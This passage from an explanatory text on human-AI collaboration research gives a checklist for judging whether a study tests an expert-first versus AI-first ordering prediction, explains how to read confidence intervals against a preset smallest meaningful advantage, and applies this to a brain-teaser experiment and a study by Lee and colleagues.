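| Did the AI make some mistakes, and did researchers score it alone on the same cases? | The study can't show whether people catch its errors, or whether there is synergy. |
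| Did the AI's version stay the same, and do the researchers name it? | Nobody can tell which AI the result describes. |
| Can graders check the outcome without relying on the AI or on polished writing? | The score may measure agreement or style. |
| Did the study use many cases as well as many people? | The result may depend on a few unusual cases. |

If a study fails any of the first three questions, its result neither confirms nor contradicts the prediction. Failing a later question weakens the evidence, sometimes enough to make it useless.

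If a study passes, researchers should use its confidence interval to judge the prediction. Before seeing the data, they should name the smallest advantage that would matter, such as 2 percentage points. If the whole interval for the expert-first advantage lies above 2, the study supports the prediction. If it lies entirely below 2, the study contradicts the claim that the advantage is large enough to matter, and if it lies entirely below zero, the opposite order is better. An interval from −3 to 6 is inconclusive, and researchers shouldn't report it as evidence that order makes no difference.

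The brain teaser experiment compares two orders, but it fails the next two questions because people gave the final answer and nobody had identified experts. It therefore doesn't test the theory, though it is still useful to a designer who wants people to consult a reliable AI more often. The experiment by Lee and colleagues has the AI finish the work but doesn't compare the two orders, so it doesn't test the theory either. Adding a group of therapists who make the final assessment after seeing the AI's would bring it much closer to a test of the theory.
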